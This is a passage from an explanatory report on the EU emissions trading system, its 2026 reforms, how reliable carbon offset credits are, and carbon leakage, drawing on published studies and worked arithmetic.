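The reserve responds to the number of saved allowances, not to the price, so if companies save more because they expect a shortage, it withholds more and makes allowances scarcer still. According to Dwyer, the price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80. Expectations of a tighter cap also contributed to the rise. In 2025 the price averaged roughly €74, and Silva (2026) reports in *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%* that auctions raised €43.2 billion.

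### Closing a coal plant under a cap

Suppose a country closes coal plants that emit 10 million tonnes a year. Their owners need 10 million fewer allowances a year, so the price falls a little and a steelworks elsewhere buys more. If the cap is fixed and companies eventually use every allowance, total emissions don't change. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed makes another rise. The same thing happens when a government subsidises wind farms or a household saves electricity. The country that closes its coal plants still gets cleaner air, and falling demand for allowances may make it politically easier to lower the cap.

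The reserve changed this once the EU began cancelling allowances. Since 2023, any allowances in the reserve above 400 million have become invalid. The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion this way, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026).

If other companies save the 10 million freed allowances, the effect of closing the coal plants depends on how many allowances companies already hold. When they hold more than 1,096 million, the reserve takes 2.4 million of the 10 million in the first year and 24 percent of the remainder in each later year, or about 7.5 million over five years. When they hold between 833 and 1,096 million, the reserve takes all 10 million in one year. If the EU then cancels them, the closure reduces total emissions. When companies hold fewer than 833 million, the reserve takes none, and someone will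 probably use the allowances later.

Announcing a closure far in advance can even increase emissions, as Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl explained in 2021. If a government promises to close its coal plants in ten years, companies expect allowances to be cheaper by then, so they save fewer now and emit more. The reserve then takes in fewer allowances, so fewer are cancelled.

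A government can avoid the problem by cancelling allowances of its own. EU law lets a country that closes a power station cancel allowances it would have auctioned, up to the station's average emissions over the previous five years. This costs the government the auction revenue, about €740 million for 10 million allowances at the 2025 price.

### Did the system cut emissions?

Emissions might have halved since 2005 without the system, because governments subsidised wind and solar power and two recessions closed factories. Researchers therefore have to estimate what covered companies would have emitted without the system.

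Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) combined national emissions data from sectors outside the system to predict how emissions in the covered sectors would have developed without it. They estimated that the system cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 percent of the EU's total, although allowances were cheap for most of that time. They attribute this to companies expecting the cap to tighten and investing accordingly.

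Sectors outside the system, such as transport and farming, are an imperfect comparison. The recession hit steel harder than farms, and subsidized renewable energy mainly replaced coal. The method adjusts for past differences between sectors, but it can't fully remove the effect of another policy aimed at power stations in the same years.

Comparing similar factories avoids much of this problem. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues used government records to match French manufacturers in the system with similar ones outside it. They could do this because many plants have boilers and furnaces too small for the system to cover. Up to 2012, the system reduced the covered companies' emissions by 14 to 16 percent, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. The companies had invested in equipment that used less energy.

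Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared matched plants in France, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain and found that the system cut emissions by about 10 percent between 2005 and 2012. But Jūratė Jaraitė and Corrado Di Maria found no reduction among Lithuanian companies up to 2010. A 2024 review of carbon pricing by Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues estimated that the EU system reduced emissions by about 7 percent on average.

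I put most weight on the factory comparisons, but they cover only manufacturing, in years when the allowance price was low. They provide little evidence about power stations, which produced most of the covered emissions and could often switch from coal to gas.

A London School of Economics analysis cited by Dwyer gives a much larger figure for recent years, crediting the system with contributing to a 41 percent cut in industrial emissions from 2021 to 2023, or about 800 million tonnes a year. That implies emissions of about 1.95 billion tonnes without the cut, close to the covered sectors' 2005 level. Higher prices should have had a larger effect, but the estimate leaves almost none of the decline since 2005 for subsidies, plant closures and expensive gas to explain, unless emissions would otherwise have grown.

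These studies also measure cuts in particular years, but a company could save an allowance in 2010 and use it to cover a tonne of emissions in 2030. The early reductions might therefore only have postponed emissions. The EU made much of the reduction permanent by cancelling 3 billion allowances.

### Keeping the cancellation rule

On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances in the reserve. It wanted to keep them as a buffer, according to the Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. The cap will be very small by the late 2030s, so a cold winter or a surge in steel production could cause a severe shortage.

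The European Parliament's environment committee voted 43 to 21 in September to keep the rule but raise the limit from 400 to 650 million allowances, according to oEnergetice.cz's *European Parliament committee wants to continue cancelling emissions allowances*. Alexandr Vondra, a Czech member of the conservative ECR Group, called the vote a missed opportunity to protect industry from higher costs and price spikes.

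In October, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on 700 million. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve* records that the Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. The Council had already promised to accept the text.

The reserve held 400 million allowances at the start of 2026, so under the old limit the EU would have cancelled any more that it took in. The new limit of 700 million leaves room for another 300 million, about a year and a half of withdrawals at the current rate. Closing a coal plant may therefore do less for the climate than before. The allowances it frees still lead to extra cancellations if the reserve fills up, but otherwise they may return to the market when supplies run short.

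This compromise seems reasonable. A buffer of 700 million allowances is more than twice the cap the Commission has proposed for 2040, and the EU can still cancel any above that level.

### The proposal for 2031–2040

On 17 July the Commission proposed much larger changes. In *Out of balance*, Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), of the German research group Öko-Institut, calculate how the new caps would apply to the EU's member countries:

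| | Current rules | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the cap, 2031–2035 | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Yearly fall in the cap from 2036 | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Cap in 2035, million tonnes | About 400 | 471 |
| Cap in 2040, million tonnes | About 0 | 302 |
| Cap reaches almost zero | About 2039 | 2048 |
| Highest rate of withdrawal into the reserve | 24% | 12% from 2028 |
| Free allowances end for industries under the EU's border levy | 2034 | 2038 |

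From 2031, a factory would receive 80 percent of its free allowances only once it had an approved plan to invest in cutting emissions in the EU, and the other 20 percent after carrying out the plan.

Part of the slower decline makes room for 260 million international credits. The EU would auction extra allowances between 2036 and 2040 and spend the money on emission cuts abroad, rather than have companies surrender the credits. If it couldn't find enough good-quality credits, the cap would fall by 2.7 percent a year from 2036 instead of 1.7 percent. The Commission would report on this in January 2033.

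The EU would also auction 250 million allowances on top of the cap and use the money to pay companies to permanently remove the same number of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The companies could do this with machines that filter the air, or by burning plant material for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground.

The auction revenue may not pay for enough removals. Graichen and colleagues use the Commission's price assumptions, in which the cost of the cheaper method, burning plant material, falls from €171 a tonne in 2030 to €148 in 2040. If allowances sold for €75, auctioning 250 million would raise €18.75 billion, enough to remove only 110 to 127 million tonnes. Allowances may well cost more by the 2030s, but their price would have to double to cover even this method. Filtering the air would still cost €251 a tonne in 2040. The extra emissions would be certain, but more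 than half of the removals meant to offset them might never happen. The EU could fix this by issuing each allowance only after someone has removed a tonne, much as Australia could have credited its water projects only once they worked.

### A slower path to zero

The best argument for the proposal is that the present cap is stricter than the EU's overall climate target. By 2040 the EU must cut its net emissions by 90 percent from their 1990 level, which leaves room for some emissions. Under the current rules, there would be no new allowances for cement works, chemical plants or aircraft by then. The Commission says lowering the cap at the present rate after 2030 wouldn't be realistic. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, calls the plan "completely climate-law proof".

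Graichen and colleagues agree that the proposed caps fit the 2040 target, but they object to the allowances from other sources, including the 250 million for removals, any that companies have saved by 2030, and 400 million that a new fund would use to support industrial investment between 2028 and 2030. If companies gradually used all of these, emissions in 2040 could be twice the cap.

The lower withdrawal rate would make this more likely. With a surplus of 1,148 million allowances, the reserve would take in 138 million in a year instead of 276 million. Supporters want slower withdrawals because a shrinking market needs some spare allowances for trading. The proposal would also lower the reserve's thresholds by 4 percent a year from 2029. The lower thresholds would help, but Graichen and colleagues still expect supply to exceed demand substantially in the 2030s.

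WWF estimates that the changes would allow another 2 billion tonnes of emissions, while Michael Bloss, a German Green member of the Parliament, estimates 1.4 billion. If the cap falls in a straight line between the values in the table, the slower decline alone adds about 1.3 billion allowances by 2040. WWF's estimate is presumably higher because it includes some of the other allowances or the years after 2040.

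Companies that invested in cleaner plants expecting allowances to become scarce object to a looser cap because it lowers the return on their investment. The collapse of the sulfur dioxide market did the same to American companies that had installed scrubbers early. Dozens of investment organisations asked the EU for a predictable system, calling policy stability the cheapest stimulus available.

National governments are divided over the system. In March 2026 ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, called it an "existential risk" to important industries, and Italy had already asked the EU to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five others urged the Commission not to gut it. In November eight countries jointly opposed calls for delay, Euronews reported in *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026).

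The July proposal passed its first vote in the Parliament on 7 December. According to Eunews' *Primo via libera dal Parlamento alla revisione dell'ETS* (2026), the centre-right European People's Party had reached a deal with the Socialists, the Greens and the Left. They accepted a more gradual decline in the cap, but wanted 75 percent of auction revenue to go towards cutting emissions in the covered sectors. The Commission had proposed that countries spend at least half this way.

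Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) describes continuing disputes over how fast industry must pay for its emissions and whether foreign credits should count. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of December, had hoped to finish by then, but an earlier Council document gave the first quarter of 2027 as the target.

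## Offset credits and their baselines, 2005–2026

The foreign credits that divide the European Parliament are offset credits. Each one stands for a tonne of emissions that a project outside the cap has avoided or taken out of the air, and a capped company may count it as its own cut. The argument for them is the same as for trading between two plants. If a German steelworks must spend €75 to cut another tonne of emissions, and a rubbish dump in Brazil can cut a tonne for €10 by burning off its methane, the steelworks can save money by paying the dump to do it. The Kyoto Protocol set up the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) to issue such credits in developing countries, which had no caps of their own. The first credits appeared in 2005.

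When plant A sells plant B a permit, A has to emit less, and a meter can show whether it did. The dump has no permits to give up, so somebody has to estimate its baseline, meaning what it would have emitted without the project:

credits = baseline − project's emissions − any extra emissions it causes elsewhere

An inspector can measure what the dump emits now. Nobody can measure the baseline, because it describes something that didn't happen.

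Suppose a cap is 100 tonnes and companies also use 10 one-tonne credits, so they emit 110. If all the credits are real, emissions elsewhere fall by 10 tonnes and the net total stays at 100. If only 4 are real, the net total is 106 tonnes, 6 above the cap, even though every company has obeyed the law. Australia took a similar risk when it raised its water limit in return for projects that had not yet been built, but officials there could at least check later whether they had been.

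### What a credit has to prove

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) lists four basic tests for carbon credits. The project must be additional, meaning it wouldn't have happened without the money from credits. The estimate of its effect must be cautious. The carbon must stay out of the air, and nobody else may count the same tonne.

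Credit estimates for efficient cookstoves can easily go wrong. A developer gives a family a stove that burns less firewood, then calculates the credits by multiplying the tonnes of wood saved by the share that wouldn't have grown back and by about 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of wood. If the developer assumes that the stove saves 2 tonnes of wood a year and that the share is 90 percent, the stove earns 3.24 credits a year. But if the family still uses the old fire on some days and saves only 1 tonne, and the true share is 40 percent, the stove prevents only 0.72 tonnes of emissions a year. Because each assumption was roughly double the true figure, the stove earned 4.5 times as many credits as it should have.

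In one Indian project, researchers gave new stoves to 96 households chosen at random from 187. Forty percent of the 96 kept using their old stoves as well, and the researchers found no evidence that the group burned less wood than the other households.

Keeping carbon stored is mainly a problem for forest projects, because a fire can release in a day the carbon behind credits that a company bought years earlier. California makes forest owners put some of their credits into a common reserve as insurance. Grayson Badgley and colleagues estimated in 2022 that fires in the programme's first ten years had used up at least 95 percent of the credits the reserve had set aside for a century of fires.

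Double counting can happen between projects or between countries. More than half of cookstove projects are in areas where another project earns credits for protecting the forest, so both may claim credit for saving the same tree. The Paris Agreement of 2015 addresses double counting between countries through accounting rules. If Myanmar cuts its emissions from 100 tonnes to 90 and sells the 10-tonne reduction to South Korea, Myanmar must report 100 tonnes, and South Korea may subtract 10 from its own total.

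### Nobody at the table wants fewer credits

A generous baseline gives the seller more credits to sell and makes them cheaper for the buyer, who needs only a certificate that his regulator will accept. He won't discover that a credit is bad by using it, because it meets his obligation as well as a good one. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did, and the organisation that certifies the credits commonly collects a fee on each one. A false credit harms everyone who shares the atmosphere, but the public is not a party to the contract.

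Regulators could challenge developers, but developers know far more about their own projects. Öko-Institut's *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* describes both this gap in knowledge and uncertainty about what is additional as inherent to crediting in general.

### Making waste gas in order to burn it

Kyoto's rules counted one tonne of HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22, as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If a factory produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 while making 100 tonnes of refrigerant, burning the waste gas earned it 35,100 credits, worth €351,000 at €10 each. Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty* (2010) quoted a campaigner who said that destroying the gas was two to five times as profitable as selling the refrigerant. EIA's *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated* counted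 about 260 million credits from HFC-23 projects.

The UN had foreseen part of the problem, so it let no new factories into the scheme and tied each factory's credits to its past output. But EIA found that many factories then produced exactly as much as they could claim credits for, and one stopped production until it was eligible again. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it than in periods when they could.

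The World Bank, which had invested in some of the projects, replied that newer factories were less efficient than the older ones in the scheme, Szabo's *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reports. Munnings, Leard and Bento point out that some of the CDM's rules were cautious and gave factories too few credits, so the net effect depends on whether this under-crediting outweighed any over-crediting.

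An estimated 68 percent of HFC-23 credits represented real cuts, meaning the gas would have been released if nobody had paid to burn it, though that figure comes from only a handful of plants. These projects were far better than their reputation. The EU stopped accepting their credits in 2013. At Russian plants that destroyed sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas, only about 16 percent of credits were real. Their waste rose abruptly when it began to earn credits, to as much as 85 times the standard rate.

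### Wind farms that needed no help

Credits can change an investor's decision only if they add enough to a project's income. A wind farm might sell electricity for $60 a megawatt-hour, with each megawatt-hour avoiding 0.8 tonnes of emissions from coal. If credits sell for $15 a tonne, the farm earns another $12 per megawatt-hour, which could decide whether it is built. At $1 a tonne, close to the price of CDM credits for much of the 2010s, it earns another 80 cents.

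Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016), in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, examined the CDM's rules and main project types for the European Commission. They judged that 85 percent of the projects, and 73 percent of the potential credit supply from 2013 to 2020, were unlikely to represent real and correctly measured emission cuts. They assessed projects by type rather than individually, so an unusually good wind farm counted as doubtful along with the rest. The emissions trading industry's association replied in a letter (IETA 2017) that the CDM's benefits had "far outweighed its shortcomings" and that the mechanism had steadily improved.

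Studies of individual wind farms support the critics. Chan and Huenteler compared 1,494 Chinese wind farms that received CDM money with others that didn't, and found no significant evidence that the funded farms had been less profitable to build. In India, Raphael Calel and colleagues found that for about half of the wind farms with credits, investors had built another without credits on a worse site, with less wind or further from the grid. Those projects presumably didn't need the money, since investors were willing to build on worse sites without it.

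### Forests above the average

California lets polluters cover a small part of their emissions with offset credits, mostly from forests. A forest owner earns credits at the start of a project if the land already holds more carbon than the regional average for similar forests.

Crediting forests for storing more carbon than the regional average fails even when the average is accurate. Suppose half of a region's forests are wet and hold 150 tonnes a hectare, and the other half are dry and hold 50, so the average is 100. The owner of an ordinary wet forest can collect 50 credits a hectare for doing nothing, so he joins. The owner of a dry forest would get none and stays out. Badgley and colleagues found that California's averages mixed different kinds of forest in this way. They estimated that about 30 million credits, or 29 percent of those they examined, were false.

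Stapp and colleagues compared 90 projects with similar land to test whether the owners had changed their behavior, and found no significant change in logging over the first five years. Investment companies had cut fewer trees, but other owners had cut more. Coffield and colleagues found much the same for 16 projects in California itself. The owners' commitments last a century, so some may yet leave trees standing that they would otherwise have sold, but owners received many of their credits at the beginning.

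In the tropics, developers sell credits for forests they say they have saved from clearing. Under the older rules, a developer picked a reference area and assumed that, without the project, the forest would have been cleared as quickly as the reference area had been in the past. In the Brazilian Amazon, clearing slowed sharply after 2004, largely because the government enforced the law, so projects with forecasts based on earlier years earned credits for saving trees that were no longer in danger.

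Thales West and colleagues compared each project with a combination of unprotected areas that, taken together, had lost forest at the same rate as the project's land before the project began. They then measured how forest loss differed between the two. Across 32 projects, they found that about 8 percent of the credits represented real reductions in forest loss. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues compared small patches of forest instead of whole areas, and their estimate was 42 percent for a partly different set of 35 projects. Verra, the organisation that certified most of these projects, objected that West's comparison areas didn't face the same threats as the projects.

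Much of the gap arises because the two teams studied different sets of projects. For the 26 projects that both studied, the estimates are 10.5 and 18.5 percent. But their results for individual projects agree only loosely, with a correlation of 0.4. The studies are therefore good evidence that developers issued far too many credits, but a poor guide to which credits a buyer should choose.

### About one credit in six

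Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies covering 2,346 offset projects and 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. They estimated that 812 million of those credits did not represent real emission reductions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% |
| Protecting tropical forests | 25% |
| Sulphur hexafluoride destruction | 16% |
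| Cookstoves | 11% |
| Forest management, United States | No significant effect, counted as 0 |
| Wind power, China | No significant effect, counted as 0 |

Counting statistically insignificant effects as zero can understate the real reductions, since small effects are hard to detect. But the figures may also overstate them, because they ignore fires and double counting, and most of the studies checked only some of the possible errors. The overall estimate that about 16 percent of credits are real shouldn't be applied to landfill gas or other types that the studies left out. Even if the true share were twice as high, most of the credits would still be false.

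More recent studies have also found problems with offsets. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, published in *Science* in 2025, found that the offsets had some benefit but continued to receive too many credits. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, a review published the same year by Joseph Romm, Stephen Lezak and Amna Alshamsi, concluded that most of the problems are too deep-seated for better rules to fix.

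### Repairs

Defenders of offsets respond that these studies cover old rules. Verra and the Gold Standard, another certifier, no longer accept wind farms in most countries. One Gold Standard method, which requires meters on the stoves or their fuel, had the lowest risk of over-crediting of the methods researchers compared.

Verra also no longer lets forest developers choose their own reference areas. It now sets one baseline for a whole region and divides it among projects according to each forest's risk of being lost. For some logging projects, the baseline is a set of similar plots that researchers track over time by inventory or satellite. If clearing slows everywhere because the price of beef falls, the comparison plots lose fewer trees too, and the project earns fewer credits. This addresses the error in Brazil, but it helps less with an owner who joins because he never meant to log,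 since monitoring the plots doesn't reveal his intentions.

Regulators could also discount credits. Öko-Institut's *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?* discussed this option in 2007. If 40 percent of credits represent real reductions, a company would surrender two and a half credits for each tonne. But a real reduction might cost $20 and a false one $1. With the discount, the company pays $50 a tonne for real credits or $2.50 for false ones, so it has a strong incentive to buy false ones, and the share of real credits falls below 40 percent.

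Under a safer rule, Washington State removes an allowance from the cap for every credit that companies use. California's legislature adopted the same rule in 2025. In the example with a cap of 100, companies that use 10 credits would still emit only 100 tonnes, and the 4 real credits would reduce net emissions to 96. False credits waste the buyer's money but don't raise emissions above the cap. However, companies lose the extra room to emit that many of them wanted credits for.

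Some buyers prefer credits for removing carbon dioxide from the air. The baseline for machines that do this is close to zero, because hardly anyone would run one without being paid. Planted trees are cheaper, but they can burn, and trees might have grown back on some of the land anyway. Malte Toetzke, one of the researchers behind the 16 percent estimate, argued in TUM (2024) for limiting credits to projects that are hard to finance otherwise. Credits would cost more, and companies would have a stronger reason to cut their own emissions. His proposal seems right, though it gives up most of the savings that made offsets attractive.

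### The Paris Agreement's first credits

The CDM closes at the end of 2026, and the Paris Agreement has its own crediting mechanism to replace it. In February 2026 the new mechanism's Supervisory Body approved its first credits, for a cookstove project in Myanmar that South Korean companies had financed. Some of the credits can go to companies in South Korea's emissions trading system, and Myanmar can count the rest towards its own target.

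According to the UNFCCC's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026), newer data and more cautious calculations gave a cookstove project in Myanmar about 40 percent fewer credits than the CDM would have. The body's chair said that each credited tonne "genuinely represents a tonne reduced". The research on cookstoves makes that hard to accept without more evidence. Of every 100 credits an average stove project earned under the older methods, about 11 were real. Issuing 60 instead would raise the real share only to 18 percent. A 40 percent cut therefore wouldn't be enough for an average project, though the Myanmar project may be much better than average.

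More than 130 campaign groups asked the UN in October to suspend the first Article 6.4 carbon credits and investigate, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026). The groups doubt the checks on the project. According to a report several of them published in June, institutions under Myanmar's military junta carry out the project.

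The rules are still changing. In May the Supervisory Body adopted a tool for estimating how much firewood grows back, the source of so much error in the stove example, and in October it approved two new methods for cookstoves. Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026), in *New Rules, Old Questions*, object that handing out a stove still doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. The mechanism also requires baselines to fall over time, which should remove some false credits whatever their cause.

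The Paris Agreement's Article 6.4 mechanism has issued very few credits so far. UNFCCC's July *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body* (2026) lists four requests for credits processed and one completed. But more than 165 projects from the older Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) have their governments' approval to move to the new one, and Fastmarkets' *Article 6.4* estimates that they could bring roughly 1 billion credits. For the next few years, how strictly the UN recalculates credits from these projects will matter more than its methods for new ones.

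### Airlines

International aviation relies on offsets more than any carbon market does. Under a UN scheme called CORSIA, airlines must offset emissions on covered routes that exceed 85 percent of the 2019 level. If those routes produce 100 million tonnes and the threshold is 85 million, every airline must buy credits for 15 percent of its emissions, so one that emits 10 million tonnes needs 1.5 million credits. The scheme does not cap emissions. Airlines may fly as much as they like if they buy enough credits, so the climate benefit of those purchases depends entirely on the baselines used to calculate the credits.

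Airlines have until January 2028 to cover their emissions for 2024 to 2026. Credits are scarce, partly because the country where a project takes place must first promise not to count the same tonnes itself. Argus Media's *UN issues first credits under Article 6.4's Pacm* (2026) reports that Myanmar has made this promise for its cookstove credits.

The EU had planned to apply its own quality criteria, on top of the UN's, to the credits its airlines use. In July 2026, with airlines facing a possible shortage of credits, it proposed dropping these extra criteria for CORSIA's first phase (Yadav, 2026, *EU proposes removing additional CORSIA credit quality criteria for Phase 1*). That would make it easier for airlines to comply, but it would also remove a check when sellers have the most to gain from a generous baseline.

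## Emissions and fishing that move outside the cap, 2009–2026

A cap can raise emissions in places it doesn't cover, which economists call leakage. If a European cement works loses an order to a plant in a country with no carbon price, Europe's emissions fall but the other plant's rise. Leakage adds to total emissions, unlike the waterbed effect, in which emissions move around under a fixed total. Similarly, Australian irrigators could pump groundwater instead of using the water covered by the 1995 Cap, which left groundwater out.

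leakage rate = rise outside the cap ÷ cut inside it

Suppose cement plants under a cap cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, 84 by burning cleaner fuel and 16 by losing orders to foreign plants, which emit 25 percent more for the same amount of cement. Emissions abroad rise by 16 × 1.25 = 20 tonnes, so the leakage rate is 20 percent and world emissions fall by 80 tonnes. If the leakage rate were above 100 percent, the cap would raise world emissions.

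Leakage includes only changes caused by the cap. A foreign plant may produce more because its own country is building more, so measuring leakage requires a baseline, as measuring offsets does.

Lost orders are only one way emissions move outside the cap. A company may keep its old European kiln running but build the next one in Morocco, a shift that could take decades to show up in the figures. A firm that already has plants on both sides of the border can move production much faster. Even if no factory moves, when Europe burns less coal, coal gets cheaper and other countries burn more of it. But a cap can also lower emissions elsewhere, when companies develop cleaner equipment and use it in all their plants.

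### Forecasts and measurements

Most of the alarming figures come from computer models of the world economy. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collected forecasts of leakage from 25 studies. The forecasts ranged from −8 to 90 percent and averaged 27 percent.

Studies of what happened in Europe have mostly found less leakage. Multinational companies should be the most likely to shift emissions, since they already own factories abroad. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) examined the emissions that 1,122 of them reported by region between 2007 and 2014. The 261 companies in the EU system did not shift emissions out of Europe relative to the others, and the results rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent. These companies also cut their emissions outside Europe. The study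 couldn't detect orders lost to rival companies, but Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, looked at trade as a whole and also found no leakage.

There is more evidence that investment moved. Nicolas Koch and Houdou Basse Mama found in 2016 that the system encouraged some German companies to invest abroad, mainly those with little heavy equipment to leave behind. Simone Borghesi and colleagues found that Italian companies in the system opened slightly more foreign subsidiaries and produced noticeably more in them.

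Carbon prices were low in those years. A low price doesn't necessarily mean a low leakage rate, because it also leads to small cuts at home. But it makes both changes hard to detect. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, got around this by studying energy prices, which vary far more between countries and industries. They found that when energy prices rise by 10 percent, a country's emissions fall by about 5.2 percent. The carbon in its exports, meaning the emissions from making them, falls by 3.2 percent, and the carbon in its imports rises by about 0.16 percent. For Germany, the arithmetic is:

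| | Million tonnes a year | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 455.9 | −23.84 |
| Carbon in exports | 153.8 | −4.94 |
| Carbon in imports | 216.9 | +0.34 |

If foreign plants make up for the lost exports and supply the extra imports, their emissions rise by 5.28 million tonnes, a leakage rate of 22 percent. The average rate across countries is 25 percent, but the rate is 7 percent for the United States and 15 percent for a group of 15 western European countries treated as one economy.

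This method probably counts some real cuts as leakage. If a German steelworks keeps all its customers but makes cleaner steel, the carbon in its exports falls, and the formula counts the difference as emissions abroad. But the method also leaves out the effect of cheaper fuel, and including it would raise the leakage rate.

Two OECD studies found similar or lower leakage rates. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated an average of 14 percent for manufacturing in 49 countries. A few industries, such as metals, leaked much more than the rest and raised the average above the median of 3 percent. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade* put the rate for cement and steel at about 13 percent.

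### What free allowances do

European factories also received most of their allowances free, which may have kept production at home. Whether free allowances do this depends on how the government hands them out. Take the cement plant from the earlier example, which emits 0.85 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of clinker, and an allowance price of €75:

| How the plant gets allowances | Carbon cost of one more tonne of clinker |
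|---|---|
| It buys them all | €63.75 |
| It gets a fixed number free | €63.75 |
| It gets 0.7 free for each tonne it makes | €11.25 |

As Montgomery's proof implies, a fixed number of free allowances makes the owner richer but doesn't make clinker cheaper to produce. If he gets more allowances for producing more, he has a reason to keep the order. He still saves €75 for every tonne of carbon dioxide he avoids by lowering emissions per tonne of clinker. Since 2021 the EU has adjusted a plant's free allowances when its output changes by more than 15 percent, which is fairly close to the arrangement in the last row.

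But the price of cement then includes little of the cost of its pollution, so builders have less reason to cut back on cement or switch to timber.

Free allowances may also have been more generous than necessary. Köveker and Sogalla (2025), in *Mitigation versus Competitiveness?*, studied German manufacturers after a reform reduced their free allowances. Firms that lost more allowances cut their emissions relative to output, with no significant loss of sales, jobs or exports. The proof predicts no such cut, so some managers evidently respond more to having to buy allowances than to the chance of selling them.

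### Power lines and idle refineries

Leakage is easier inside one country. In 2009 ten north-eastern American states capped carbon dioxide from their power stations under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Neighbouring states had no cap but could send electricity into the region over shared power lines. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, found that coal stations inside the scheme generated less and gas stations in the surrounding area generated more, even though complying cost little.

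*Beneficial Leakage* (Fell and Maniloff, 2015), an earlier version of this research, estimated that a quarter of the apparent cut in emissions had leaked. It also found that shifting generation to power stations outside the cap lowered total emissions by an extra 1 percent, because those stations were cleaner. If a coal station under the cap that emits 1 tonne per megawatt-hour stops and a gas station outside it that emits 0.4 tonnes takes over, 40 percent of the cut leaks, but total emissions still fall by 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

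The results from California are less encouraging. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) covers 2,806 plants belonging to 511 listed companies from 2010 to 2015, a period that includes the start of California's cap in 2013. Companies that had trouble raising money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33 percent compared with their plants elsewhere. The same companies' emissions in other states rose by 29 percent compared with those of companies that had no plants in California. Companies with easy access to money changed little in California or elsewhere.

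A company that can borrow freely will run every profitable plant, but one that is short of money has to choose among them, and the cap made the Californian plants a worse choice. These companies often had similar plants with spare capacity in other states, so they could move production without building anything. They also had to pay for part of their emissions, because California's free allowances in 2014 covered an average of 349,000 tonnes per plant, less than their plants there emitted.

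Bartram and colleagues also report that these companies' total emissions rose by as much as 21 percent. Moving production can't easily explain that increase, because refining a barrel of oil in Texas instead of California should raise emissions in Texas by about as much as it lowers them in California. Some of the increase may have come from the companies' recovery from the recession. The evidence that the companies moved production is stronger than the evidence that the cap raised their total emissions.

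### Boats with time on their hands

Fishing boats can leave a regulated fishery and fish elsewhere. In May 2010, regulators divided New England's catch of cod and other bottom-dwelling fish among cooperatives called sectors. A cooperative could let its best boats catch all its members' shares, and 448 of the 819 members were inactive in 2011. The inactive members still had boats and nets, and many already had permits to fish farther south in the Mid-Atlantic.

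Cunningham, Bennear and Smith (2014), in *Spillovers in Regional Fisheries Management*, compared members with Mid-Atlantic fishermen who had never landed the New England species. Inactive members' landings of Mid-Atlantic fish rose by 1,296 pounds per four-month period relative to that group. For all members, the value of these landings rose by $5,050. The shift was clearest for summer flounder and scup, which boats catch with the same trawl nets and sell to similar buyers.

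The evidence is mixed, though. The researchers repeated their calculations as if the programme had begun in 2008, which should have shown no effect, but they found one for several of the other results. For the inactive members, the weight of the catch rose significantly but its value did not.

The Mid-Atlantic fisheries had their own total allowable catches. If boats were already reaching those limits, the newcomers caught fish that other fishermen would have caught, without increasing the total catch. In a fishery with no cap, the newcomers could have depleted the stock.

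Alaska tries to prevent boats in a quota programme from fishing more in neighbouring fisheries by setting sideboard limits. If the boats entering the programme used to take 8 percent of the catch in a neighbouring fishery, they must stop fishing there once they have together taken 8 percent. The Mid-Atlantic managers knew the New England programme was coming but decided against such limits.

### Wider caps

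A wider cap leaves fewer places for emissions to move to. In the forecasts that Chen and colleagues collected, covering another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. One of the studies predicted that leakage through trade would fall from 28 to 3 percent if China joined Europe's efforts. China added steel, cement and aluminium to its carbon market in 2025, but its allowances still cost far less than Europe's.

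Covering imports can also fail if sellers rearrange their contracts. California requires allowances for the electricity it imports. A supplier with a dam and a coal plant can assign the dam's power to California and the coal plant's to customers in other states. California's recorded emissions then fall, although both plants run as before.

### The EU's border levy

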